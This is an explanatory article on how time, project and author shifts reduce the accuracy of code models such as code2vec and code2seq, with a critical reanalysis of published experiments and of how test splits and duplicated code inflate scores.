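# How Changes of Time, Project and Author Reduce the Accuracy of Deep Learning Models of Source Code

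## Code models, their two tasks and what distribution shift means

A code model is a neural network that takes program source code as input and predicts a function's name, a comment that describes the function, or the next piece of code. Programmers use such models inside their editors. Researchers usually test them, as Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022) describe in *CodeS*, by splitting one dataset into a training part and a test part that follow much the same distribution. In use, the model receives different code because the project has moved to a new release, the company has started another project, or a new colleague writes code differently. A distribution shift is such a difference between the training data and the data a model later works on. It usually lowers accuracy, by anything from a fraction of a percentage point to more than half of the original score.

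### One method, two tasks

The Java method below counts the spaces in a piece of text.

```java
int countSpaces(String text) {
    int total = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < text.length(); i++) {
        if (text.charAt(i) == ' ') {
            total++;
        }
    }
    return total;
}
```

Code summarisation is the task of writing a short description of code. *Impact of Evaluation Methodologies on Code Summarization* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) identifies method naming and comment generation as its two most studied forms. To test method naming, a researcher removes a method's name, such as `countSpaces`, and checks whether the model can produce it from the rest of the code. In comment generation, the model writes a sentence, such as "Returns the number of spaces in the text", which is compared with the programmer's own comment.

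Code completion means predicting a missing or next piece of code from the code around it. For example, after a programmer types `if (text.`, the model should predict `charAt(i)`. Some models use only the code before the cursor, while others also use the code after it. The completion benchmark *C3-Bench* (2026) defines a conventional instance as a prefix, a suffix, the missing middle and a set of unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the completed code works.

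Labelled data for both tasks is easy to get, because programmers have already written the right answers. Li, Chen and Yang (2021) chose the tasks partly for this reason in *Estimating Predictive Uncertainty Under Program Data Distribution Shift*, since datasets for tasks such as detecting duplicated code need a great deal of labelling by hand.

### How the models learn and predict

Training works in much the same way for all these models. A model is a function with many adjustable parameters, $\theta$. For a training input $x$, it computes a probability for every possible answer, and a loss function compares these probabilities with the answer $y$ that the programmer wrote. The usual loss is $-\log P_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is about 0.11 if the model gave the right answer a probability of 0.9 and about 2.3 if it gave 0.1. Gradient descent then moves every parameter a small step in the direction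 that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole training set many times. Training uses only this code, and as Li and colleagues point out, its success on other code depends on the assumption that test examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the training examples.

The models differ in how they represent code and in what they can output. Much of the work on shift in method naming uses code2vec, which Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues (2018) introduced in a paper of the same name. It begins by parsing a method into an abstract syntax tree, a tree whose inner nodes are statements and expressions and whose leaves are names and constants. It then collects paths from one leaf to another. In `countSpaces`, one path starts at the `total` in `total++`, climbs through the `if` and the `for` to the method's body, and descends through `return` to the last `total`. A path and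 the two leaf values at its ends make up a path-context. The statement `x = 7`, for instance, yields

⟨x, NameExpr ↑ AssignExpr ↓ IntegerLiteralExpr, 7⟩

where the arrows mark steps up and down the tree. For each method code2vec samples up to 200 path-contexts and ignores their order.

Every leaf value and every path has its own vector of learned numbers, of length $d = 128$ in the final model. For path-context $i$, code2vec joins the three vectors end to end into $c_i$ and compresses the result to length $d$ with a learned matrix $W$, so that $\tilde{c}_i = \tanh(W c_i)$. An attention mechanism then computes a weight for each path-context and takes the weighted average:

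$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(\tilde{c}_i \cdot a)}{\sum_j \exp(\tilde{c}_j \cdot a)}, \qquad v = \sum_i \alpha_i \tilde{c}_i$$

Here $a$ is another learned vector, and the code vector $v$ represents the whole method. In one of the paper's examples, a method looks for a target in a field called `elements`. Code2vec gave the largest weight, 0.23, to the path from `elements` to the statement that returns `true`, and correctly proposed the name `contains`.

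To choose a name, code2vec compares $v$ with a learned vector $t_y$ for each name $y$ that occurs in the training data:

$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(v \cdot t_y)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(v \cdot t_{y'})}$$

*Towards Demystifying Dimensions of Source Code Embeddings* (2020) reports that code2vec gives the name `swap` a probability of 95.47% for a three-line method body that exchanges two integers. Code2vec assigns probabilities only to names from its training data, so it can never output any other name. About 13% of the names in Alon and colleagues' test data had not appeared whole in training, so code2vec could not predict them. Alon and colleagues accepted this limitation because the rival models that could compose new names were far slower, and fewer than 3% of those models' predictions contained anything new.

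An experiment in the same paper is directly relevant to distribution shift. Alon and colleagues hid parts of the input from the trained model and measured its F1 score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true names. The score was 58.4 with the full input, 40.6 with only the leaf values, and 12.3 with only the paths. They did not retrain the model for each reduced input, so the figures probably understate how useful the paths could be alone. Still, code2vec evidently depends heavily on the words in the code, many of which programmers choose freely, unlike the language's fixed keywords.

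A second family of models builds the answer piece by piece. In code2seq, which Alon, Levy and colleagues (2018) presented in *code2seq*, one part of the network, the encoder, turns each syntax path into a vector node by node. Another part, the decoder, produces the name one sub-token at a time, so that `setMaxConnectionsPerServer` comes out as "set", "max", "connections", "per", "server". The probability of the whole name is the product of the probabilities of its sub-tokens, each of which depends on those before it:

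$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t P_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

Such a model can assemble familiar sub-tokens into a name that no training project contains. When trained on nine Java projects and tested on a different one, code2seq reached an F1 of 43.0 and code2vec reached 18.6. With 9,000 training projects, the scores were 59.2 and 42.7. The ability to compose names does not explain the whole difference, because code2seq also splits the identifiers in its input into sub-tokens, and that step alone added about 10 points in another model. Comment generators commonly use the same encoder-decoder design and output English words.

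Most recent systems are pretrained transformers. A transformer is a network built on attention, which lets its representation of each token, or unit of text, draw on other tokens in the input. Developers first pretrain it on a very large general body of code or text, then often fine-tune it by training it further on examples of one task. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, describes the common pretraining exercises. In next-token prediction, the model predicts each token from the ones before it. In fill-in-the-middle, a form of code completion, it receives the beginning and end of a passage and has to restore the middle. *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models* (2026) still uses this exercise, applying it to models for coding agents. Experiments on distribution shift tend to use smaller and older transformers.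 For example, *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes CodeBERT and CodeT5 among the five models it studies.

Pretraining makes it harder to say which code is unfamiliar to a model. The Stack v2, a public training corpus that the survey describes, holds roughly 900 billion tokens in more than 600 programming languages. A project absent from the fine-tuning data may well be in a corpus of that size.

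### Two ways for a distribution to change

Let $x$ be an input, such as a method body or the code around a gap, and $y$ the right answer. The training data follow a distribution $p(x, y)$ and the test data a distribution $q(x, y)$. A distribution shift occurs when $q(x, y) \neq p(x, y)$. Since $p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, the two can differ in the inputs, in the answers that go with them, or in both.

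When only $p(x)$ changes, statisticians speak of covariate shift. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat. In code, a different programmer might write the counting method like this:

```java
int countSpaces(String line) {
    return line.length() - line.replace(" ", "").length();
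}
```

The correct name is the same, but the rewrite removes the loop, the counter and the variable `text`, along with nearly every path-context that code2vec could have used. Smaller rewrites leave more in common. The code2seq paper compares two methods that count a character's occurrences, one with a `for` loop and one with a `do-while` loop, and finds syntax paths that differ in a single node.

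When $p(y \mid x)$ changes, the same input has a new correct output. *SHIFT15M* (2021), which describes a fashion dataset, calls this concept drift, and other authors call it concept shift. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from PyTorch, a Python library for deep learning. Programmers once called `torch.gels()` to solve least-squares problems. In August 2019 PyTorch's developers deprecated it (discouraged its use ahead of removal) in favour of `torch.lstsq()`, which they deprecated in June 2021 in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq()`. The lines before the cursor can be identical in all three periods, but the correct completion differs.

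The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More varied training code should help with an unfamiliar way of counting spaces. More code from 2018 would only make the model more likely to suggest `torch.gels()`; it needs newer examples, or the library's version number as part of its input. The classification depends partly on what $x$ includes. If $x$ includes the version number, the rule linking inputs to answers no longer changes, and the same event becomes a change in the inputs.

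*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of a change in $p(y \mid x)$ is ill-defined when the test data include inputs that the training distribution could not have produced, and proposes a replacement that researchers can estimate from finite samples. New code contains many such inputs because few methods, apart from very short ones, exactly repeat an earlier one. A drop in accuracy alone does not distinguish covariate shift from concept shift.

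### Time, project and author

Time shift means that the test code comes from a later date or release than the training code. Project shift means that it comes from software projects absent from the training data, and author shift means that it comes from developers whose code is absent from that data. Li and colleagues were the first to measure the three side by side. They motivate them with the example of a company that trains a model to find misspellings in one of its projects. The project receives commits (recorded changes) and grows into a new version. The company also wants to reuse the model on its other projects to save the cost of training again, and employees who had no part in the original project begin to contribute to it.

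Project shift comes in degrees. *Exploring Distributional Shifts in Large Language Models for Code Analysis* (2023) distinguishes code from an unseen organisation, an unseen project and an unseen module (a component within a project). A new module in a familiar project still shares that project's conventions and helper functions, while code from a new organisation may share neither with the training code.

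In real development, shifts of time, project and author usually occur together. Bogomolov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2020), in *Authorship Attribution of Source Code*, explain this through a developer's work context, which includes the part of the codebase they work on, the application domain, the project's naming rules and utilities, and the tools in use. Developers tend to work in different parts of a codebase, so a change of author often brings a change of subject matter. Some developers join late, so newer code includes more work by newcomers. A developer who moves to another project adopts its conventions.

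How researchers divide code into training and test sets determines which mix of causes lies behind the drop in accuracy they measure. Bogomolov's team studied models that identify who wrote a method, using code from IntelliJ IDEA, a programming editor. Its public history covered 500 developers and the years 2004 to 2020. Cutting the whole history by date added too much noise, because the earlier portions held no code by programmers who joined later. The team therefore sorted each developer's methods separately and cut each sequence into ten equal parts, which kept the mix of authors constant over time. Even then, they acknowledge, some of the drop in accuracy as training and test code grew further apart in time could come from changes in the project rather than in the developers. Hu and colleagues control for subject matter by using solutions to set programming problems. Their programmer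 and time shifts compare programs that solve the same problem.

### Measuring the loss

Accuracy is the percentage of test examples the model answers correctly. Under exact match, a generated name or comment counts as correct only if it is identical to the reference.

F1 over sub-tokens gives partial credit for partly correct names. Precision is the share of predicted sub-tokens that occur in the true name, recall is the share of the true name's sub-tokens that the model predicted, and F1 is $2PR/(P + R)$. For `countSpaces`, the prediction `count` has a precision of 1, a recall of 1/2 and an F1 of 0.67, while `countBlankSpaces` has an F1 of 0.8. The prediction `spacesCount` has an F1 of 1 because order does not matter, but it is not an exact match.

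BLEU, the most common score for generated comments, measures how many of a comment's words and short word sequences, usually up to four words long, also occur in a human-written reference. It has several variants, so scores from different papers may not be comparable. *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* (2021) compares these variants with human judgements. A fall in BLEU also may not reliably show how much worse readers would find the comments. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026), a systematic review, covers studies with conflicting results on this point. Some found strong agreement between BLEU and human ratings, while others found weak agreement and got better results by using a language model to judge the comments.

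Papers report losses in percentage points or as relative losses, and the two are easy to confuse. If accuracy falls from 50% on familiar code to 40% on shifted code, the loss is 10 percentage points. The relative loss is those 10 points divided by the starting accuracy of 50%, which gives 20%. A fall from 20% to 10% is also a loss of 10 points, but a relative loss of 50%.

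## The three shifts measured side by side in seven Java projects

In 2021 Li and colleagues measured how time shift, project shift and author shift each affect the accuracy of the same two kinds of model. They found large losses in accuracy for most new projects and authors and almost none for later releases. However, the three comparisons differ in more than the kind of shift, and the losses vary widely with the project or author tested. In 2022 Hu and colleagues copied the study's method of holding out programmers, and in 2026 Shi and colleagues cited the study among the field's benchmarks.

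### The data and the two models

The code comes from seven open-source Java projects on GitHub, each at four dates. The table gives the versions that Li and colleagues list.

| Project | What it is | Nov 2013 (training) | Apr 2016 | Apr 2019 | Feb 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch | search engine | 0.90.6 | 2.3.2 | 6.6.2 | 7.11.1 |
| Gradle | build system | 1.9 | 2.13 | 5.3.0 | 6.8.3 |
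| Presto | distributed database query engine | 0.53 | 0.145 | 0.220 | 0.248 |
| WildFly | application server | 8.0.0.Beta1 | 10.1.0.CR1 | 17.0.0.Alpha1 | 23.0.0.Beta1 |
| Hadoop | framework for processing large datasets | 2.2.0 | YARN-2928 | OZONE-0.4.0 | 3.2.2 |
| Hibernate | library linking Java objects to database tables | 4.3.0.CR1 | 4.2.23 | 5.3.0 | 5.4.29 |
| Spring | application framework | 3.2.5 | 3.2.17 | 5.2.0.M2 | 5.3.4 |

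To measure time shift, Li and colleagues pooled all seven projects, trained on 26,436 files from the 2013 versions, and tested on 2,538 files from each later date.

For project shift, each model was trained on one project and tested on another. The three pairs, with the training project first, were Spring and Gradle, Hibernate and Hadoop, and Presto and Elasticsearch. All the code dates from February 2021, so no time gap separates training from test data. The training sets are much smaller here, between 4,615 and 5,810 files.

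For author shift, the researchers used only Elasticsearch and chose the four developers with the most commits. They trained on 7,137 files by `jasontedor` and tested on between 2,378 and 2,760 files from each of `martijnvg`, `s1monw` and `kimchy`. They do not explain how they assigned files that several people had edited, which must be common in a project with hundreds of contributors. They give the Elasticsearch version as 5.4.29, which is Hibernate's number in their release table and presumably a slip for 7.11.1.

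In each case, the score on familiar code comes from a validation set of files that the model did not train on, taken from the same releases, project or author as its training files.

The naming model is code2vec, with vectors of length 100 instead of the original 128. The completion model, which is much simpler, looks up a learned vector for each token around the gap and passes these vectors to one fully connected layer, in which every input feeds every output, to predict the missing token. Li and colleagues trained both models for 300 passes over the data and measured accuracy in both tasks. For naming, they counted only exact matches, following Allamanis, Peng and Sutton (2016) in *A Convolutional Attention Network for Extreme Summarization of Source Code*.

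### Accuracy under each shift

The table below gives all 18 results. Each accuracy cell shows the score on familiar code, then on shifted code. Each loss cell shows the loss in percentage points, then the relative loss.

| Shift | Training and test data | Naming accuracy (%) | Naming loss | Completion accuracy (%) | Completion loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 2013 → 2016 | 29.96 → 29.86 | 0.10 (0.33%) | 45.45 → 45.40 | 0.05 (0.11%) |
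| Time | 2013 → 2019 | 29.96 → 29.70 | 0.26 (0.87%) | 45.45 → 44.90 | 0.55 (1.21%) |
| Time | 2013 → 2021 | 29.96 → 29.14 | 0.82 (2.74%) | 45.45 → 44.29 | 1.16 (2.55%) |
| Project | Spring → Gradle | 28.47 → 27.25 | 1.22 (4.29%) | 48.35 → 40.13 | 8.22 (17.00%) |
| Project | Hibernate → Hadoop | 55.02 → 28.38 | 26.64 (48.42%) | 50.83 → 39.15 | 11.68 (22.98%) |
| Project | Presto → Elasticsearch | 47.39 → 20.11 | 27.28 (57.56%) | 50.44 → 40.10 | 10.34 (20.50%) |
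| Author | `jasontedor` → `martijnvg` | 45.66 → 45.22 | 0.44 (0.96%) | 47.81 → 47.67 | 0.14 (0.29%) |
| Author | `jasontedor` → `s1monw` | 45.66 → 24.93 | 20.73 (45.40%) | 47.81 → 44.79 | 3.02 (6.32%) |
| Author | `jasontedor` → `kimchy` | 45.66 → 23.31 | 22.35 (48.95%) | 47.81 → 44.41 | 3.40 (7.11%) |

The largest relative losses in naming are 2.74% for time, 57.56% for project and 48.95% for author. In completion, they are 2.55%, 22.98% and 7.11%. Li and colleagues conclude that a change of project reduces accuracy the most and a later release the least.

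The completion results support that order fairly well, since every project pair showed a larger loss than every author. The naming results support it less well. The move from Spring to Gradle caused a loss of only 4.29%, far less than the move to `s1monw` or `kimchy`, and the move to `martijnvg` caused a smaller loss than seven years of releases did. With only three project pairs and three test authors, the largest losses are a poor guide to the loss to expect from a typical new project or colleague.

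### Some projects are harder to name than others

A model may lose little accuracy on new code because it copes well with the change, or because it did badly on familiar code to begin with. The second explanation probably applies to the Spring model, which named only 28.47% of held-out Spring methods correctly, whereas the Hibernate model named 55.02% of held-out Hibernate methods correctly. On their unfamiliar projects, the two models scored about the same, at 27.25% and 28.38%. Their relative losses of 4.29% and 48.42% differ so much because their scores on familiar code were far apart.

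The code completion results are another reason to doubt that Gradle is simply similar to Spring. On this task, the three pairs have similar starting scores, between 48.35% and 50.83%, and the Spring model lost 17% of its accuracy on Gradle.

The test projects also differ in difficulty. Allamanis and colleagues had earlier studied method naming in these seven projects and others. They trained a separate model for each project and tested it on other files from the same project, so their scores involve no project shift. The next table shows their best method's F1 scores beside the losses that Li and colleagues measured.

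| Training → test project | F1 within the training project | F1 within the test project | Relative gap in F1, no shift | Relative loss in accuracy, with shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring → Gradle | 36.8 | 36.3 | 1% | 4% |
| Hibernate → Hadoop | 58.7 | 38.4 | 35% | 48% |
| Presto → Elasticsearch | 46.7 | 31.7 | 32% | 58% |

Even a model trained on Hadoop's own code scored about a third lower than a model trained and tested on Hibernate. The order of difficulty was the same with the other three approaches that Allamanis and colleagues compared, both for training projects and for test projects. So a good part of the loss on Hadoop and Elasticsearch may come from moving to a project whose methods are hard for any model to name. The F1 gap cannot be subtracted from the loss, because the two studies used different scores, models and versions, and Allamanis and colleagues removed methods that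 override inherited ones.

Li and colleagues could have separated the effect of changing projects from the difficulty of Hadoop by also training a model on Hadoop and testing it on held-out Hadoop files. The gap between that model and the Hibernate model on the same files would be the loss from training on a different project. Swapping the training and test projects in each pair would also have helped. If Hadoop is just harder, a model trained on Hadoop should do nearly as well on Hibernate as on Hadoop, or even better.

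The author results lack the same control because no model was trained on the code of `s1monw` or `kimchy`. Their methods may be harder to name regardless of who wrote the training code. Li and colleagues suggest instead that the losses are uneven because `jasontedor` and `martijnvg` may have similar writing habits. But they did not measure anyone's habits, and the developers may also have worked on different modules.

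The same gap weakens their more general conclusion that the degree of shift determines how much accuracy falls. They had an independent measure of the shift in time, the number of years between releases, but none for the shift between authors. Later in the paper, they rank the three authors' degree of shift by how far accuracy fell, which makes the conclusion true by definition.

Elasticsearch appears in two of the experiments, so their results can be compared. The model trained on Presto named 20.11% of Elasticsearch methods correctly. The model trained on `jasontedor`'s Elasticsearch code did only a little better on the code of `s1monw` (24.93%) and `kimchy` (23.31%). Training on the same project apparently helped little in these two cases, though it must have helped a great deal with `martijnvg`'s code. The experiments used different samples of test files, so a gap of a few points between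 them means little.

### Why the time losses look so small

The time model had two advantages over the other models. It trained on roughly five times as many files as the project models, and those files came from seven projects instead of one. Both the amount and the variety of training data affect code2vec's accuracy. In the code2seq experiments, its F1 on unfamiliar projects more than doubled when the number of training projects grew from nine to about 9,000.

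Alon and colleagues explain that code2vec needs so much data because it gives every identifier and every path its own vector. The model therefore treats `newArray` and `oldArray` as unrelated names, and two paths that differ in a single node as unrelated paths. It cannot represent a path or value absent from training. Alon and colleagues trained on 14 million methods, about eight per file. At that rate, the time model here had about 220,000 methods and the project models had between 38,000 and 48,000. Part of the difference between the time and project losses could therefore come from the size of the training sets. A matched test would run one model, for instance one trained on Hibernate's 2013 code, on both later Hibernate code and Hadoop.

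The naming model in the time experiment also had little accuracy to lose. It scored 29.96% on familiar code, only slightly more than the Spring and Hibernate models scored on projects they had never trained on. Allamanis and colleagues similarly found that one model trained on pooled data from all their projects gave significantly worse results than one model per project. A network that has learned few of the patterns specific to a codebase will not lose much accuracy when those patterns change.

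This objection is weaker for completion, where the time model started at 45.45%, not far below the project models. It lost at most 1.16 points over more than seven years, while the smallest loss from a new project was 8.22 points. The training data still differed, but that difference would have to explain a sevenfold gap. Li and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that most files in a project do not change between releases, although they don't report how many.

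### Two old branches in the 2016 test data

The release table has errors relevant to time shift. Large projects often maintain several versions at once, with most development on the newest branch and fixes on older branches for users who have not upgraded. A release from 2016 can therefore consist largely of much older code.

This seems to have happened with Hibernate. The training version is 4.3.0.CR1, but the version for April 2016 is 4.2.23, from an earlier branch, so testing on it is in a sense a step backwards from the training code. Hibernate (2014) described 4.3 as the new stable version in April 2014, when it issued a few necessary fixes for 4.2. In August 2015, Badner (2015) told the project's developers in *Hibernate ORM 4.2 and 4.3 branches* that active maintenance of both branches was ending because version 5.0 was out.

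Spring has a similar problem, because its training version (3.2.5) and its 2016 test version (3.2.17) both come from the 3.2 line. By 2016, Spring 4 was the current generation. Hoeller (2015), in *Spring Framework 3.2.x EOL on Dec 31, 2016*, promised only occasional maintenance releases for 3.2 until the end of that year. The Spring test code thus contains few of the changes its developers made between 2013 and 2016.

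Two of the seven projects contribute test code for 2016 that is closer to the training code than the dates suggest, perhaps because Li and colleagues picked releases by date without checking the branch. The loss for that year, 0.33% in naming and 0.11% in completion, is therefore probably too low. The later decline also looks steeper than it was, since both projects jump to version 5 in the 2019 data.

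Other entries have less serious problems. YARN-2928, the Hadoop entry for 2016, is a development branch for a new feature, not a numbered release. The Hibernate entry for April 2019 is 5.3.0, but endoflife.date's *Hibernate ORM* dates version 5.3 to May 2018, so the code was nearly a year older than its label. None of these problems affects the 2021 releases of Hibernate and Spring, which come from much newer release lines than the training code. The largest time losses, 2.74% and 2.55%, come from 2021, so the branch mix-up cannot explain why they are small.

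### Does a simpler network lose less?

Li and colleagues also conclude that simple networks are more robust to distribution shift, because the naming model lost more accuracy than the completion model. They argue that the naming model's extra layers and parameters made it more likely to overfit, or learn details of the training data that do not hold elsewhere.

Naming lost more than completion in all but two comparisons, although the paper states that it did so on every dataset. Between Spring and Gradle, completion lost 17.00% and naming 4.29%. On the 2019 releases, completion lost 1.21% and naming 0.87%.

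Where accuracy fell more for method naming than for code completion, the task may be the reason. If a method in Elasticsearch has a name that no method in Presto has, the Presto model is bound to get it wrong, and removing layers from code2vec would not help. Completion is easier when the missing token is a keyword or another symbol that Java programs share. Accuracy would probably fall by different amounts on the two tasks even with the same network.

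Code2vec also shows little sign of being a complicated network. Alon and colleagues deliberately chose a simple model so they could train it on more data, and they suspected that its relative simplicity let it generalise across projects. They stopped training when the validation score stopped improving, and reached their best result after 30 hours, or about ten passes over the data. Li and colleagues list 300 passes over far fewer methods, which gives any network much more opportunity to memorise. They do not report accuracy on the training data, which would show whether either model had overfitted.

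A fair test has to keep the task the same and change only the network. Hu and colleagues ran such a comparison on another task, recognising which set problem a program solves. Their simplest network ignores the order of tokens and consists only of fully connected layers. They compared it with a convolutional network, which detects short patterns in the token sequence. The results do not favour either one consistently:

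- When the test programs came from new programmers or a later period, the simple network lost less in three of four tests. On one Python dataset with new programmers, for example, it lost 3.90 points and the convolutional network lost 10.29.
- When the test programs contained unusual tokens, the simple network lost more in all three tests. On the Java dataset it lost 40.99 points and the convolutional network lost 23.16.

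CodeBERT, a much larger pretrained transformer, did better than both on all of these tests, so a network can be far more complex without losing more accuracy. The comparison does not show that bigger networks are more robust, because CodeBERT's advantage may come from pretraining rather than size.

### How much could be chance

Li and colleagues report one accuracy figure for each test, with no repeated training runs or error bars. A neural network starts from random parameters and trains on the data in random order, so a second run would give somewhat different scores, but readers cannot tell from the paper how different.

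The error from testing on a limited number of methods is easier to estimate. If a model names a share $p$ of $n$ methods correctly, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If each file has eight methods, as in Alon and colleagues' corpus, a time test set of 2,538 files has about 21,000 methods. At an accuracy of 30%, the standard error is then about 0.32 points for one test set and about 0.45 points for the difference between two, so differences of up to 0.9 points could easily arise by chance. All three naming losses for time fall within that range, as does the loss of 0.44 points on `martijnvg`'s code, but the losses of 20 points or more are far outside it.

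This calculation is rough. The true error is larger because methods in one file resemble each other, but chance differences between the test sets would be smaller if the sets share many unchanged files. Accuracy also falls in calendar order in both tasks, which is some evidence that the time losses are real. Four scores would fall in that order by chance only once in 24 times. The second task adds less evidence than it seems to, because both tasks use the same releases.

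For projects and authors, the number of cases matters much more than the number of methods. Thousands more methods from Gradle would make the 4.29% loss more precise, but would not narrow the gap between it and the 57.56% loss on Elasticsearch. To estimate the usual loss on a new project, researchers would need many more than three pairs.

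## How the choice of test data changes the measured loss

Li and colleagues could not tell how much accuracy their models lost by moving to a new project and how much they lost because names in Hadoop and Elasticsearch are hard to predict. Nie and colleagues avoided this problem by training models on different data and testing them on the same methods. In their comment generation test, a Transformer lost three quarters of its BLEU score when the project was unfamiliar and about a seventh when the code was only newer. Near-copies of training code in the test data explain much of this difference, and they can also change which model scores best.

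### Three ways to divide the same code

In a mixed-project split, researchers shuffle the methods of all projects together, so the training data usually contains other methods from the same project as a test method, and often from the same class. In a cross-project split, each project goes entirely into either the training data or the test data. In a time-segmented split, the training code comes from before a date and the test code from after it. Of the 18 earlier papers on code summarisation that Nie and colleagues reviewed, 15 used a mixed-project split, four used a cross-project split (one paper used both) and none used a time-segmented split.

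Each split represents a different use of the model. The mixed-project split fits a developer who has commented half of a project and wants a model to comment the rest. The cross-project split fits a project with no comments, so the model must learn from other people's code. The time-segmented split fits an editor plug-in that learned from last year's code, including the team's own, and suggests a comment whenever a programmer finishes a method. Nie and colleagues consider this last use the most realistic. They find the mixed-project split rather artificial even for its own purpose, because a model may learn from one project's 2020 code to describe another's 2018 code while also doing the reverse.

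### Testing every model on the same methods

The procedure has six steps:

1. Nie and colleagues took 160 large Java projects from GitHub as they stood at the start of 2019, 2020 and 2021, and collected the methods that had comments. If a method stayed the same from one year to the next, they kept only the earliest copy. This left 77,475 methods, each with the period in which it first appeared in that form.
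2. Within each project and period, they randomly marked 70% of the methods for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing.
3. Separately, they divided whole projects at random in the same proportions.
4. They combined these pieces into three training sets. The mixed-project set has the training methods of every project, the cross-project set has all methods of the training projects, and the time-segmented set has every project's methods from before 2019.
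5. For each pair of splits, they kept the methods that both splits reserve for testing. The mixed-project and cross-project models, for example, share a test set of held-out methods from held-out projects.
6. They cut all three training sets to 50,879 methods and removed test methods that exactly duplicated training or validation data.

Step 5 controls for harder test projects by testing both models on the same 3,362 methods in comment generation. The models differ only in that the mixed-project model was trained on other methods from those projects. Step 6 rules out the amount of training data as an explanation, which Li and colleagues' comparison of time and project could not do.

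In the time comparison, the training methods date from before 2019, the validation methods from 2019, and the test methods from 2020. The test code is therefore at least a year newer than the training code, but it comes from the same projects. A time-segmented score therefore does not measure how well a model would do on a project absent from its training data.

The table gives scores in pairs, first for the mixed-project model and then for the cross-project or time-segmented model on the same test methods. Losses are in points, with the relative loss in brackets.

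| Model | Score | Unfamiliar project | Loss | Later code, familiar projects | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | BLEU, comments | 58.1 → 14.1 | 44.0 (76%) | 65.6 → 56.3 | 9.3 (14%) |
| Seq2Seq | BLEU, comments | 53.8 → 13.7 | 40.1 (75%) | 61.7 → 53.2 | 8.5 (14%) |
| DeepComHybrid | BLEU, comments | 45.0 → 11.4 | 33.6 (75%) | 52.6 → 43.2 | 9.4 (18%) |
| code2vec | F1, names | 57.9 → 16.7 | 41.2 (71%) | 63.7 → 56.2 | 7.5 (12%) |
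| code2seq | F1, names | 46.5 → 33.0 | 13.5 (29%) | 46.9 → 42.9 | 4.0 (9%) |

All five models lost much more on an unfamiliar project than on later code. Li and colleagues found the same order, but the evidence here is stronger because each comparison uses the same test methods and equal amounts of training data. Nie and colleagues also trained each model three times, but they randomly divided the projects only once, so another set of test projects could give somewhat different figures.

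### Why code2vec and code2seq change places

code2vec's F1 was 11.4 points higher than code2seq's in the mixed-project test, where the training and test data came from the same projects, but 16.3 points lower in the cross-project test, where they came from different projects. A researcher who ran only one of these tests would therefore choose the model that does worse on the other.

This happens because code2vec can only predict whole names from its training data, which helps when the test project's names are among them. If a project has twenty methods called `createParser`, most of them will probably be in the mixed-project training set, and code2vec only has to recognise the rest. Code2seq, which builds names from sub-tokens, makes more mistakes with familiar names but can get at least part of an unfamiliar name right.

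Code2seq's advantage on new projects comes mostly from names that were partly right. It gave the exact name for 7.6% of methods in those projects and code2vec for 6.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. On familiar projects, code2vec gave the exact name for 42.7% of methods and code2seq for 17.6%.

In an appendix, Nie and colleagues tested the role of repeated names by removing the 72.5% of test methods whose names also occurred in the training data. Code2seq then outscored code2vec under all three splits, including by 39.9 to 28.1 with mixed-project training and by 30.3 to 14.3 with time-segmented training. Nie and colleagues write that their findings still hold after such filtering, but the reversal in the two models' ranking disappears. Code2vec was ahead on familiar projects because most of the names there were repeats.

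### How copies inflate a score

Programmers copy files between projects, paste methods within them and generate boilerplate code automatically. If a test method has a copy in the training data, a model can get it right from memory. Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, describes the effect on a score as a weighted average. For a test set in which a share $d$ of the examples are copies of training code,

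$$s_{\text{reported}} = (1 - d)\, s_{\text{new}} + d\, s_{\text{copied}}$$

where $s_{\text{new}}$ is the model's average score on new code and $s_{\text{copied}}$ its average on copies.

The effect can be large, as results on TL-CodeSum, a Java dataset with a mixed-project split, show. *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* reports the scores of five models on this dataset before and after exact copies were removed from the test set, which reduced it from 8,714 methods to 6,449. One of the five models has the same Transformer design that Nie and colleagues used, and its score on a common variant of BLEU fell from 45.19 to 27.99, a loss of 17.2 points or 38%. With $d = 0.26$, the formula gives this model an average score of about 94 out of 100 on the copied methods, so it must have reproduced nearly all of their comments word for word.

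Exact copies are easy to find, but near-copies are more common. Allamanis counted two files as duplicates if their sets of identifiers and constants overlapped by at least 80%, with a slightly looser condition on how often each one occurs. He then scored the same trained models on test files with and without such duplicates:

- Code2vec's F1 in method naming fell from 50.98 to 44.71, a loss of 6.3 points or 12%.
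- A small neural network for code completion predicted 55.1% of all tokens correctly with duplicates and 49.1% without, a loss of 6.0 points or 11%.
- On identifiers alone, the same network fell from 17.7% to 8.6%, a loss of 9.1 points or 51%.

Identifiers are affected most because a rare variable name is hard to guess unless the model has seen the file. Allamanis also found that the inflation grew as he made the completion network larger, presumably because a larger network can memorise more. A test set with many copies can therefore rank a large model above a small one because of memorisation. *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* reports a similar problem with Rencos, a model that finds the most similar method in the training set and uses it to write the comment. When the researchers deliberately added methods from the training set to the test set, every model's score rose,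 but Rencos's rose especially steeply. Two other models, CodeNN and Astattgru, also swapped places in the ranking.

Splitting by project removes many, but not all, of the duplicates shared between training and test data. In a large Java dataset from the code2seq paper, Allamanis expected 24.1% of test files to have a duplicate in the training data after a random split by file, and found 8.9% under the original split by project. Part of the gap between mixed-project and cross-project scores therefore comes from this difference in duplication.

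### The losses without near-copies

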